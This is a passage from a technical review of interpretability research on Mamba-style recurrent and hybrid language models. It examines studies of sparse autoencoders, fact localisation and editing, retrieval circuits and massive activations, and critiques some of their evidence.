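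The Jaccard scores also fall in a suspiciously narrow range, with nearly all of them between 0.35 and 0.41. The correlations that Wang and colleagues measured ran from below 0.2 to above 0.95, as one would expect from a mixture of simple, complex and meaningless features. The narrow range could arise if the Mamba features were active on a large share of tokens and matched Pythia features that were active on almost every token.

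Nagaraj and colleagues also interpret the three features that failed the threshold. One responds to the headings of link sections at the end of Wikipedia articles, and they suggest that it helps the model reset its state. Another responds to web addresses, hyphens and foreign words, while its Pythia counterpart responds only to line breaks after times in tables. They suggest that Mamba's limited state forces unrelated items into one feature. But a smaller dictionary can have the same effect, as the paper acknowledges, and Mamba's autoencoder had 12,288 features while Pythia's had 32,768. Nobody measured the state or intervened on it, so both of their explanations remain guesses.

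### Activation subspace bottlenecks

Mohan and colleagues make the strongest practical claim for interpretability tools on recurrent models, which is that these tools found a defect in Mamba and showed how to fix it. Their sparse autoencoder compresses 768 numbers to 230 and serves mainly as a summary of the activations. They choose what to change in Mamba-130M as follows:

1. Split the model's weights into components of which each input uses only a few, and compute an entropy for each layer from how strongly the components contribute. Layer 20 stands out with 1.19, compared with 1.02 and 0.92 for its neighbours.
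2. Among the layer's 768 "subspaces", which appear to be single coordinates of its activations, keep those that vary most across texts. This leaves 668, which the paper calls delta-sensitive, after the step size Δ.
3. Set each of the 668 to zero in turn and measure how often the model still predicts the next token correctly. Removing any one of 435 subspaces lowers accuracy by more than 2%, and removing any one of another 155 changes it by at most 2%.
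4. Test scaling factors from 0.1 to 100, then multiply the 435 subspaces by 5 and the 155 by 2.

The selection keeps 87% of a layer and the final intervention amplifies 77% of it, which is too much to locate a narrow bottleneck. High variance also doesn't show that the step size is responsible, since the write vector and the input vary with the text too.

The scaling factor came from a grid search with erratic results. Accuracy was 47.0% without steering, 43.0% at a factor of 1.5, 47.4% at 2, 46.0% at 3, 47.2% at 4 and 48.5% at 5. Because accuracy fell four points at a factor of 1.5 but not at 2, the noise is probably larger than the 1.5-point gain at the chosen factor of 5.

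The deletion experiments conflict with each other. Zeroing any one of the 435 subspaces supposedly hurts the model, but zeroing the whole delta-sensitive group raised accuracy from 63.5% to 78.0%, and removing layer 20 raised it to 77.0%. Mohan and colleagues conclude that the layer restricts the flow of information. That would explain why deletion helps, but not why amplifying the same subspaces fivefold also helps.

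Steering improved performance by 8.27% on average across seven state space models and six benchmarks. For Mamba, the paper reports an average gain of 23.32% and a largest gain of 17.5%, the latter on the instruction-following test IFEval. An average can't exceed the largest value, so the two figures must use different units or one of them is wrong. In a separate comparison of layers, the steered Mamba scored 72.5% on IFEval, the same as without steering. That comparison still shows that the choice of layer and subspaces matters, since the same scaling in other layers lowered the score to between 59% and 69%, and scaling random subspaces in layer 20 gave 67%.

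The paper also argues that Mamba stores facts in fewer places than a transformer does, and reports that disturbing the relevant subspaces raised perplexity on factual prompts by 394.1%. That figure is for one relation, the network that first broadcast a programme, for which perplexity rose from 44.6 to 220.4. Over the nine relations tested, the increase ranged from 46% to 475%, with a median of 128%. In the transformer, perplexity fell for seven of the nine relations. Since disturbing these subspaces usually made the transformer better at recalling facts, the method probably picked the wrong ones, so the comparison is weak evidence about where transformers store facts.

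### The retrained Stable-Mamba

Mohan and colleagues then trained a modified model, Stable-Mamba, from scratch to confirm their diagnosis. It runs three recurrences in parallel, with different initial rates of forgetting, and combines their outputs. It also has new gates, adjustable compression, rescaled residual connections and gradients, and sparse attention around layer 20. At 130 million parameters, it raised the average score on RULER, a set of retrieval and question-answering tasks, from 72.6% to 81.7%, and the average on Long Range Arena from 52.0% to 68.0%.

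These gains can't be credited to removing the bottleneck, because Mohan and colleagues lacked the computing power to test the changes separately. Sparse attention alone might account for much of the improvement, since attention helps recurrent models with retrieval. The largest gain was on Pathfinder, from 60% to 95%, where GPT-2, an ordinary transformer, scored 100%. Mohan and colleagues report that Stable-Mamba adds only 256 parameters, but they also give each of the three recurrences its own weights and estimate that the model needs 2.8 times as many operations per token.

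The "long-context" tests used short inputs: 1,000 tokens for RULER, 256 for LongBench v2 and 100 for Long Range Arena. Every version of Mamba scored 100% accuracy on the shortened LongBench v2, with or without steering, so that measure can't distinguish them. Mohan and colleagues didn't apply their steering procedure to a transformer, so even if the gains are real, they don't show that a recurrent model is easier to diagnose or repair than a transformer.

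### Why these tools transfer

Tools that act on the residual stream transfer most clearly. Paulo and colleagues point out that the tuned lens requires only that each block normalise its input and add its output to a running vector. An LSTM with the same connections between its layers would also meet this condition, although its recurrence is nonlinear. The success of the tuned lens on Mamba is therefore evidence of parity between architectures, not of a benefit from linearity.

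Developers now use sparse autoencoders on current models of both kinds. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) releases them for every layer of three Qwen3 transformers and four Qwen3.5 hybrids. The 8-billion-parameter transformer and the 9-billion-parameter hybrid both have residual vectors of 4,096 numbers, and their autoencoders have the same dictionary size and limits on active features. All the Qwen-Scope autoencoders work on the residual stream, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes in a comparison of such releases. A feature there may depend on information that came through a recurrent state, but the autoencoder doesn't show how the state stored it. Young's atoms for state writes address that storage directly.

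## How purely recurrent models recall facts and retrieve from context

Explaining a whole behaviour requires tracing information from the tokens that supply it to the final prediction. Researchers have tried this for two behaviours in models without softmax attention. One is factual recall, where the answer comes from the weights, as when a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The other is retrieval, where the answer appears earlier in the text and the model's recurrent state has to carry it forward.

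### Locating and editing facts in Mamba

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, compared Mamba with the transformer Pythia, both with 2.8 billion parameters. They used causal tracing to find where each model recalls a fact:

1. Run the model on a prompt about one subject, such as the sport Michael Jordan played, and record its internal values.
2. Run it on the same prompt with a different subject, such as Pelé, so that the answer changes.
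3. Repeat the second run with one internal value restored from the first, and measure how much of the original answer's probability returns.

If the probability of "basketball" is 0.8 in the first run, 0.1 in the second and 0.45 after the restoration, the restored value has an indirect effect of (0.45 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 0.5.

Across 400 facts, two places had large effects: the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and the last token of the prompt in the later layers. Transformers show the same pattern. The output of Mamba's recurrence had a strong effect only at the end of the prompt, much like attention in GPT models. But in Pythia, the MLPs matter at the subject and not at the end, which suggests that they recall the facts. No part of the Mamba block behaved this way.

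Sharma and colleagues found that the block's output matrix, a linear map applied after the recurrence and the output gate, mattered most at both places. The test itself partly produces this ranking, because blocking the matrix's output also blocks the two parts that feed into it. When they subtracted the separate effects of those parts, a clear effect remained at the subject.

They then edited facts with ROME (rank-one model editing), a method developed for transformers. It treats a weight matrix W as a memory that receives a vector k identifying the subject and returns a vector with facts about it. ROME searches for a vector v* that makes the model give a chosen false answer, then changes W so that k produces v*. The simplest such change is

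W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / ‖k‖²,

since multiplying this matrix by k gives exactly v*. The correction has the same form as a write in Gated DeltaNet, but it changes the weights permanently, whereas a write changes only the state.

Sharma and colleagues tested edits on 2,000 facts, checking whether the new answer became more likely than the old one, whether the edit still worked when the question was reworded, and whether answers about similar subjects stayed the same. Edits to any of the block's three large matrices worked in a range of early and middle layers, and edits to the output matrix worked best. Early-layer edits to the matrix that feeds the convolution and recurrence often failed when the question was reworded, and edits to the output gate's matrix failed abruptly in some middle layers.

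A third experiment tested whether one linear map could replace everything the model does between representing the subject and producing the answer. For each type of fact, the researchers estimated the map from the model's derivatives on five examples. The map reproduced more than half of the answers for 10 of the 26 types in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. Mamba's linear recurrence evidently didn't make the step from subject to answer any more linear than it is in Pythia.

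Pythia may not be typical of transformers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that Qwen-based models recall facts mainly in early attention layers, so some differences between Mamba and Pythia could also appear between two transformers.

### Blocking the path between two tokens

In a transformer, researchers can stop information from passing directly from one token to another by setting a single attention weight to zero. Sharma and colleagues tried the equivalent in Mamba by subtracting one token's contribution from the recurrence's output at a later token. The model could often still use the blocked token's information because the short convolution had already mixed it into the next three tokens. The SiLU function that follows the convolution makes it hard to subtract that information exactly.

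They settled for a less precise intervention, replacing the token's input to the convolution with an average value, which hides the token from all later positions. Hiding the subject hurt recall when they did it in the earliest layers, where the model combines the tokens of names that span several, and in layers 43 to 48, where the information moves towards the answer.

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) returned to blocking information flow between individual pairs of tokens, setting the corresponding entries of the hidden attention matrices to zero in nine consecutive layers at a time. They tested Mamba, Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba and GPT-2 on 672 facts that all the models knew, and later added Llama 3 and Mistral. In every model, stopping the last token from reading the subject in the later middle layers clearly lowered the probability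 of the right answer.

The two studies are compatible. Endy and colleagues blocked every subject token at once, which removes most of the signal, but the convolution can still pass some of it through the tokens just after the subject. The measured drop therefore probably understates how much the model depends on the subject.

Other paths differed between architectures. GPT-2 relied on the words that express the relation (such as "is owned by") in its early layers, while the recurrent models relied on them in later ones. Only GPT-2 depended heavily on the first token of the prompt. This second difference probably comes from the mixer, because softmax weights must add up to one, so a head has to put weight on some token even when none is relevant.

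Such interventions can be hard to interpret. In the final nine layers of Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, stopping the last token from reading what it had itself written to the state raised the probability of the right answer to nearly one, even for facts on which the model's confidence had been low. Endy and colleagues have no explanation for this.

Mamba's weights contain a decay rate for each channel, which softmax heads lack, so they could also sort the channels from slowest to fastest decay before running any text. Blocking the slowest third had nearly the same effect as blocking all channels, while blocking the fastest third had little effect. This is partly true by construction, since a channel that decays quickly retains little information about the subject to block. But the sorting does let an analyst rule out many channels from the weights alone.

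### The indirect-object circuit

Most attempts to find a complete circuit in a recurrent model have used small models and simple tasks. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses a task that researchers had already studied in GPT-2. Each prompt names three people, then says that two of them gave something to the third, but ends before the third person's name. For example, the model should complete "Anna, Ben and Clara went to the market. Clara and Anna gave a book to" with "Ben". Mamba-370M, which has 48 layers numbered from 0, gets about 96% of these prompts right.

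The researchers replaced each layer's input at each position with the corresponding input from a prompt with a different name. Layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects, as they did when whole layers were removed. The researchers then blocked all task-relevant information from moving between tokens and restored this movement one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Every set of layers found this way included layers 39 and 15, but only 18% included layer 0, so layer 0 seems to process tokens mostly without moving information between them.

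Inside layer 39, the convolution moves each name one position forward, and the recurrence then writes it to the state. Changing the convolution's previous-token input at the position after a name changed the answer, which supports this account. Wang and colleagues later found the same off-by-one pattern in Mamba-130M.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also swapped names by averaging the recurrence's input over many prompts for each name, then subtracting one name's average and adding another's. The model then preferred the new name in more than 95% of cases. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but those from the second mention of a name weren't, so an earlier layer must already have marked the repetition.

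They had expected that names could be added and subtracted like vectors, because the state update is linear. The swap's success only weakly supports that reasoning, since they edited the input to the recurrence and not the state, and similar vector arithmetic works in the residual stream of transformers. They learned little from plots of the step sizes, which might have shown names entering and leaving the state.

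The study located a bottleneck and showed what passes through it, but its account of the circuit is far from complete. An automatic search for the most important connections between layers, followed by further pruning, gave a reduced network that answers 88% of new prompts correctly. But in a version of the search that tracks token positions, 40 of the 48 layers still receive at least one name directly from the input. Nobody has explained what layer 15 does or how later layers turn layer 39's output into a name. The study also tested only single-token names and prompts from four templates.

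### Associative recall

The indirect-object task requires both retrieval and keeping track of who has already been mentioned, while associative recall tests only retrieval. The model reads key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and must produce the matching value. For example, after K 4 P 7 M 2 P, the answer is 7.

In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models of seven architectures on this task, with 32 pairs per sequence and 8,192 possible symbols. They then changed the relevant key in the sequence, which removes the information needed to answer, and restored the original activations at one position in the second layer's input. If restoring them at the value (the 7) recovers the answer, the first layer has stored the key there and a later layer retrieves the pair, which is called induction. If restoring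 them at the final P recovers the answer, the first layer has already finished the retrieval.

The table gives the probability of the right answer, in per cent, for the largest models. The Based architecture alternates short convolutions with linear attention.

| Model | Original sequence | Key changed | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
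| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

The other two architectures, H3 and BaseConv, failed to learn the task. Although Based retrieves with a linear recurrence, it uses the same two-layer mechanism as the transformer, so the difference in the last two columns doesn't match the distinction between linear and softmax mixers.

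Mamba's first layer works in two steps, with a convolution that moves information about the key to the token after the value, where the recurrence can store the pair. This happened in nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some extent. When Arora and colleagues removed the convolution or shortened it to a single token, Mamba no longer learned associative recall, but a convolution over two tokens was enough.

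But the recurrence can form associations too. In a second task, associative treecall, a grammar generates the sequences, and the distance between a key and its value varies. Mamba without a convolution still scored 93.4%, slightly above Based at 92.2%. Restoring activations in that model showed two-layer induction like a transformer's. The short convolution is therefore a shortcut for neighbouring tokens, and Mamba uses it when the task permits. Attention models can use it too. Arora and colleagues note earlier work which found that a single attention layer can learn induction if it is given a two-token convolution.

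### A recall mechanism with a formula

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) derives how much a simplified Mamba can recall. The simplification removes the gates and nonlinear functions, leaving one layer of linear attention with a two-token convolution in front. The convolution joins each token to the one before it. For every pair, the layer adds a product of the compressed value and the compressed key to its state.

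The trained state looks like random numbers, but every step from token to state is now a matrix multiplication. Koren and colleagues could therefore multiply the state on both sides by matrices calculated from the weights and recover a table of all possible keys and values. The table's large entries corresponded to the pairs the model had read. When they removed the convolution, recall failed completely.

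Compression makes the stored pairs interfere with each other, and the amount of interference can be calculated. For F facts, a vocabulary of V symbols, token vectors of D numbers and N state entries per channel, the probability of answering a single query correctly is roughly

Φ(√(ND/(F + N)) − √(2 ln V)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 16 facts, 1,024 symbols and D = 64, the formula predicts 44% for N = 4, 81% for N = 8 and 97% for N = 16. Trained linear models followed the curve closely. Full Mamba layers with gates also followed it after the researchers replaced F with about half its value, a correction they fitted to the results and didn't derive.

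This result shows one of the clearest benefits of linearity in the literature, because it gives a quantitative prediction and a way to read the state. However, the proof and the decoding apply only to a model without gates. Part of the result also solves a problem that softmax attention doesn't have, since a transformer's cache keeps the key-value pairs separate. An analyst can multiply out the weights of a single attention head in much the same way, because its query-key scores and its value-output map are also products of matrices.

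### Gather and aggregate

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) describes the same retrieval mechanism in three large pretrained models. One is the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, and the other two are recurrent: Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama. In each model, a gather head condenses each section of the text, such as one option in a multiple-choice question, into the section's last token. An aggregate head in a later layer then picks out the relevant summary and moves it to the position where the model answers.

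The main test was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in which the model must name the letter of the right option. Bick and colleagues cut Llama down to its first 18 layers and kept only one head in each of the last two of those. The shortened model scored 66.3%. It scored 24.4% without the gather head and 25.6% without the aggregate head, both close to what guessing would give. Its average on tests of general knowledge was 39% in all three cases.

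In the recurrent models, the mechanism was tested by masking the hidden attention matrices so that gather heads could attend only within one answer option and aggregate heads only to the summaries. Accuracy stayed the same. But the unmasked weights were more spread out than in Llama, and the aggregate heads also attended to the neighbours of the summary tokens. The shortened Llama reached 98% of its full MMLU score with one aggregate head, while Llamba needed two to reach 95% and Falcon-Mamba needed four to reach 86%.

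To measure how much of the retrieval gap comes from these heads, the researchers trained each Mamba-2 layer separately to copy the corresponding Llama layer. The assembled model scored 33% on MMLU, while Llama scored 67%. Restoring Llama's layer 17, which contains two strong aggregate heads, raised the score to 50%, closing half the gap. Restoring just one of those heads raised it to 44%. Restoring most other layers made no difference or lowered the score. Llamba partly inherited the location of its heads from Llama, because it learned from Llama layer by layer. Falcon-Mamba had no such teacher, so it is better evidence that recurrent models develop the mechanism by themselves.

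A model that spreads retrieval over more heads loses less performance when some are disabled, but it is harder to analyse. Disabling 20 retrieval heads in Llama lowered its MMLU score from 68.1% to 38.1%, while disabling 30 in Llamba lowered it only from 60.7% to 58.1%. In Bick and colleagues' figures, Llamba's perplexity on LAMBADA rose from 4.1 to 7.4 and its already low score on extracting facts from web pages fell by almost a tenth, although they write that it kept over 95% of its performance on retrieval and knowledge tasks.

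Bick and colleagues' account appears to conflict with that of Arora and colleagues, who found different mechanisms in transformers and Mamba. Bick and colleagues attribute the conflict to the models studied, since shallow networks trained on one artificial task may solve it differently from large models trained on ordinary text. In both accounts, though, the model first combines related tokens at one position and then retrieves the result. The accounts differ mainly in which component combines the tokens.

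### Retrieval failures caused by the gates

A state that is too small, the usual explanation for poor retrieval, can't be the whole reason when the question comes before the text, because the model then needs to keep only the answer. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) tested this case in *Beyond State Capacity* with two Mamba-2 models of about 8 billion parameters. The prompt named a person, listed a phone book of 150 or 400 entries, and then asked for that person's number. Accuracy fell as the phone book grew. In one of the models, writing the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled accuracy on long phone books.

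The researchers ran both versions of each prompt and copied only the step sizes at the ten digits of the correct number from the marked version to the unmarked one. This raised accuracy almost to the level of the marked prompts, and the reverse swap lowered it to the level of the unmarked ones. Multiplying the same step sizes by a large constant made accuracy nearly perfect, while multiplying them by a small one severely reduced it.

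The intervention on ten tokens covers every layer and head, so it involves 71,680 gate values in the model with 56 layers of 128 heads. That is still far fewer than the roughly 59 million numbers in the model's state.

Linear probes suggested that the gates were wrong because information about which entry was relevant reached them too late. With the marker, a probe could tell from a token's representation that its entry was relevant after one or two layers. Without it, this took nearly ten layers, and the information appeared in the gates several layers after that. Copying the gates one layer after another showed that the early and middle layers mattered most for retrieval, so some of the layers that should have stored the relevant entry had already run by the time the gates reflected its relevance. A frozen-gate analysis would miss this cause because it holds the gates fixed.

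### How much the recurrence helped

In several of these studies, the part that explained the behaviour was outside the recurrence. Fact editing worked best in the output matrix, and a short convolution paired the tokens in the name and recall circuits. The recurrence then carried the result across the text, an essential step but the one that needed the least explanation. Causal tracing, ROME and the method of searching for important connections also came from transformer research.

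Some evidence also suggests that functions are harder to locate in a recurrent model. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) looked for Mamba heads whose gates respond unusually strongly to boundary tokens such as line breaks. In Mamba-2, disabling these heads reduced success at finding a hidden item from 30 out of 30 to 0. But disabling a different, almost entirely separate set of heads had an equal or larger effect on the measure they used to locate the circuit. In the original Mamba, where they examined single channels instead of heads, the channels selected by their gate responses were responsible for the effect. The difficulty may therefore come as much from the size of the units as from the recurrence.

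The strongest evidence that the mixed state can be read comes from *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026). Wang and Reid used Jacobian lenses to recover concepts that a model needs to reach an answer but doesn't write down. These lenses are linear maps, estimated from a model's derivatives, that translate internal values into words. In Mamba-2, a lens on the state recovered the concepts better than a lens on the residual stream in all six groups of tasks. Editing the state alone could also steer the models' output.

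Most of the other successful interventions avoided the mixing problem. The name swap changed a token's information before it was written to the state, and the phone-book experiment changed gates at known positions. An analyst who knows which token matters can therefore intervene about as precisely as in a transformer. Removing that token's information once it is in the state is harder, and in Mamba the convolution has by then copied part of it into what neighbouring tokens write.

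## What recurrent layers do in hybrid models

Most current large models with linear recurrences are hybrids, so an analyst has to understand both the recurrent and the attention layers, and what they pass to each other. A recurrent layer may also do something different in a hybrid than in a purely recurrent model.

A hybrid model has two memories, the attention layers' cache and the recurrent layers' state, and the state can be larger on short inputs. In Qwen3.5-4B, the recurrent states hold 12.6 million numbers, and the cache reaches that size only after 768 tokens, according to *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026).

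### What each memory contributes

In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B on a context, deleted either the attention cache or the recurrent state, and then let the model read the question normally. The models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up items from a small dictionary or list when they had only the cache, but their accuracy fell to zero when they had only the recurrent state.

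For instructions such as "answer only in French", the results were reversed. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy with only the state and about 1% with only the cache. A model with only the cache could still name the language it was supposed to use, but it replied in English.

Deleting a memory puts a model in a condition that didn't occur in training, which could cause failures. So Afendulev and colleagues also combined the attention cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. Each context had its own dictionary and its own language instruction. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the value from the context that supplied the cache, in the language requested in the context that supplied the state.

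The split is less complete for questions about longer documents. In *Balancing Memory Pathways*, Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3.5-4B answered 30.2% of these questions correctly. It answered 20.2% when only attention could bring information from the document to the question, and 5.1% when only the recurrent state could. The recurrent layers mattered more when a question required several pieces of evidence. They also mattered more for predicting ordinary text, where removing them raised the loss by 3.7 and removing attention raised it by 1.3.

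These results broadly fit the hypothesis, tested in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025), that retrieval in hybrids depends exclusively on the attention layers. But finding where a model stores a dictionary doesn't explain how an attention layer determines which entry to look up.

### The Encode–Address circuit

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, November 2026) traced that second step in Qwen3.5, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and Granite 4.0, which uses Mamba-2. Each prompt contained eight pairs such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", a question about the value of one key, and the start of the reply, "The value of mango is", so that the next word had to be the answer.

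Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers, numbered from 0, in eight groups of three recurrent layers and one attention layer. When Zeng and colleagues cut the model off after each layer in turn, retrieval stayed at chance until they included attention layer 19. They call this layer the reader, and they studied the blocks of recurrent layers around it in two ways:

1. Removal sets the recurrent mixers' outputs in one block to zero at every position and leaves the MLPs in place. It tests whether the model needs the block.
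2. Transplantation uses two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. It copies a block's output at the final token from one run into the other, and tests whether the model then answers the first prompt's question.

Removing the first block (layers 0 to 2) lowered accuracy from 1.00 to 0.01, and removing layer 0 alone lowered it to 0.05, but transplanting the block's output at the final token had no effect. Zeng and colleagues call it the Encode block because it preserves the identity of each token for later layers. Retrieval accuracy stayed at 1.00 when they replaced the block with a linear map that processes each token separately, so this part of the circuit doesn't depend on recurrence. The replacement did raise perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to 44.7.

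Transplanting the output of the block just before the reader (layers 16 to 18), called the Address block, made the model answer the other prompt's question in 99% of cases, and the reader's attention moved to the corresponding dictionary entry. No other block had this effect.

To find out what the Address block contributes, Zeng and colleagues recomputed the reader's attention with either its query or its keys taken from a run without that block. The reader picked the right entry in only about half of the prompts with the altered query, but in all of them with the altered keys. The Address block therefore mainly builds the query, which the attention layer uses to do the lookup.

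The information about which key to look up comes from the Address block's recurrent state. Zeng and colleagues ran both prompts up to the second-to-last token, copied the states of the three Address layers from one run to the other, and let the receiving run process its own final token. This also redirected retrieval in 99% of cases. Retrieval did not change when they instead copied the states of the first block, the states of the block before the Address block, or the Address block's input at the final token.

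The result doesn't show that the state can hold a retrieval target for long. The reply repeats the queried key, so the key appears only two tokens before the last one, or three in another version of the prompt. The short convolution also reaches back that far, and Zeng and colleagues don't say whether they copied its history with the states.

### Backup routes and larger models

Removing the Address block from the 9-billion-parameter model left accuracy at 1.00, but the reader's attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, and the model's preference for the right value over an alternative fell by half. Accuracy held because later recurrent blocks carry a weaker signal of which key the question named, and attention layers 23 and 27 used it to recover the answer. An analyst who only removed blocks and measured accuracy would have missed the block that determines the answer.

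Testing single layers would also have missed it in the Qwen models with 0.8 and 9 billion parameters, where transplanting any one layer of the Address block never changed the answer. In the 1-billion-parameter Granite model, however, transplanting just one layer redirected 93% of answers.

The table shows how the circuit changes with model size. The figures appear to be averages over three prompt formats, which is why accuracy after removal is 0.92 rather than 1.00 for the 9-billion-parameter model.

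| Qwen3.5 model | Address blocks | Accuracy after removing them | Answers redirected by transplanting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 2B | 1 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 1 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 9B | 1 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 27B | 5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 35B-A3B (3B active per token) | 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

In the two largest models, no single block can redirect the answer. Each block guides different attention layers, so an analyst has to find the right combination of blocks. The softmax layers make this search easier because their attention weights can shift even when the answer stays the same. In the 7-billion-parameter Granite model, for example, transplanting the first of two Address blocks moved the first reader's attention to the other entry but changed the answer in only about 5% of cases.

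### Moving a block between Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2

Zeng and colleagues also moved Address blocks between the two model families. They fitted linear maps to translate between the models' internal vectors, without changing either model's weights. In one experiment they transplanted only the block's output. In the other they replaced the receiver's block with the donor's, which then processed the receiver's text. The last four columns give the receiver's accuracy in the replacement experiment and its controls.

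| Donor → receiver | Answers redirected by output | No block | Per-token linear map | Donor block, mixers set to zero | Donor block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.8B → Granite 1B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Granite 1B → Qwen 0.8B | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 9B → Granite 7B | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Granite 7B → Qwen 9B | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

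The controls show that neither the linear maps nor the donor's MLPs can account for the results on their own, so the donor's recurrent layers must be contributing. The result in the last row is weaker. In that test, Qwen was cut off after layer 19 so that later layers couldn't compensate, and its accuracy with its own block was 0.75.

The transfer suggests that an explanation of one hybrid's Address block may also apply to another hybrid with a different update rule. It doesn't show that the block's role requires a linear recurrence. A softmax layer can also copy a key from two tokens back, and Zeng and colleagues didn't try inserting a block from a transformer.

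### Retrieval after the last attention layer

*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) found a similar division between recurrent and attention layers in a harder task. It used stories in which, for instance, a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden. To answer where the ball is, the model first has to identify "Alice", a name that isn't in the question. In hybrids that alternate the two kinds of layer, recurrent layers passed this intermediate key forward and attention layers did most of the conversion from key to place. In Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95% of that conversion, although only four of the 28 mixing layers are attention layers.

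Kale and colleagues then looked at the recurrent layers after the last attention layer. They replaced those layers' states with states from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped places, and compared the result with that of using states from the unswapped story. In Nemotron-H, the swapped states multiplied the odds of answering with Bob's place rather than Alice's by 2.7. Four of the seven hybrids they tested showed such an effect. When they rearranged the facts so that Alice's name and her position in the list pointed to different places, the answer moved towards the place stored with the name.

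This result qualifies the claim that only attention retrieves. It doesn't contradict the zero accuracy that Afendulev and colleagues measured, because the swap changed the odds without changing which answer ranked first, and an accuracy test only detects changes in the top answer.

The unrolled sum guided this experiment because it describes a Mamba-2 state as values stored under keys. A linear recurrence alone isn't enough for this kind of retrieval: RecurrentGemma has one, but its state is a vector with no keys for a query to match, and it showed no such retrieval. Two hybrids with Mamba-2 states also showed none, although a smaller model derived from one of them did. A Mamba-2 state therefore allows this kind of retrieval but doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it.

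### Massive activations around attention layers

Recurrent layers also prepare the input to attention layers in a way that is largely unrelated to the content of the text. In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual vector at particular tokens, often the first, are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. In transformers, these "massive activations" persist through most of the middle layers. In August 2026, Su and colleagues reported that in hybrids they instead spike just before each attention layer.

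Across five recurrent designs and 500 texts, the largest value in a run of recurrent layers was in the last layer before attention at least 99.4% of the time. When attention layers were closer together, the values stayed high between them. Su and colleagues also trained small hybrids from scratch with the attention layer at different depths, and the largest value moved with it.

In one spike they traced in detail, layer 11 added a large value to one coordinate of one token. In attention layer 12, later tokens attended heavily to that token, and the same layer then added a value of opposite sign that cancelled most of the spike. Such a token is called an attention sink, and it receives the weight that a softmax head has to assign to some token.

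The spikes matter to performance. In six hybrids, Su and colleagues set the four largest coordinates of the first token to zero at the input of every attention layer. Average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. On PIQA it fell only from 70.1% to 66.8%, but on the hardest hidden-item test it fell from 36.9% to 4.3%. When they set four random coordinates to zero instead, in two models, accuracy stayed close to normal.

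An analyst who looked only at the recurrent layers would find an enormous value with no apparent purpose, because its effect comes in the next attention layer. The spikes also appeared in hybrids built on RetNet, whose decay is fixed, so they don't require input-dependent gates. The best explanation is that softmax attention causes them.

### Do hybrids retrieve in a known way?

Earlier work on transformers identified three ways a model finds an item in a list. Suppose a prompt says which object is in which box and asks for the box with the hat. A positional mechanism stores the hat's place in the list and retrieves the box at that place. A lexical mechanism retrieves the box stored with the word "hat". A reflexive mechanism uses a stored pointer to the answer itself. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, September 2026) measured how often models use each mechanism by copying internal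 vectors between prompts designed so that each mechanism would give a different answer.

The study's main comparison covers 22 models without recurrent layers, and a preliminary analysis adds three hybrids. The ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive answers combined was 0.72 for Qwen3.5-4B, well within the range of 0.59 to 1.85 for transformers that encode position the same way in every layer. The ratios for RecurrentGemma 2B and Granite 1B were 0.59 and 0.60, but nearly half of their answers fitted none of the three mechanisms.

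That may mean some hybrids retrieve in a way nobody has described yet. But small transformers also gave many unclassified answers, 43% for Qwen3 1.7B and 41% for SmolLM3 3B, so model size could explain much of the poor fit. RecurrentGemma and Granite differed more clearly in their reflexive answers, which made up less than 10% of their classifiable answers, the lowest share in any model tested. For now, analysts shouldn't assume that a retrieval mechanism found in transformers explains a hybrid's answers.

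### Transplanting a state or a cache

None of these experiments needed the recurrence to be linear. Removing a block or copying its output works on any network, and an LSTM also has a state that researchers could copy. Zeng and colleagues needed one step to move everything an Address layer had retained, because the layer's state has a fixed size and belongs to no particular token.

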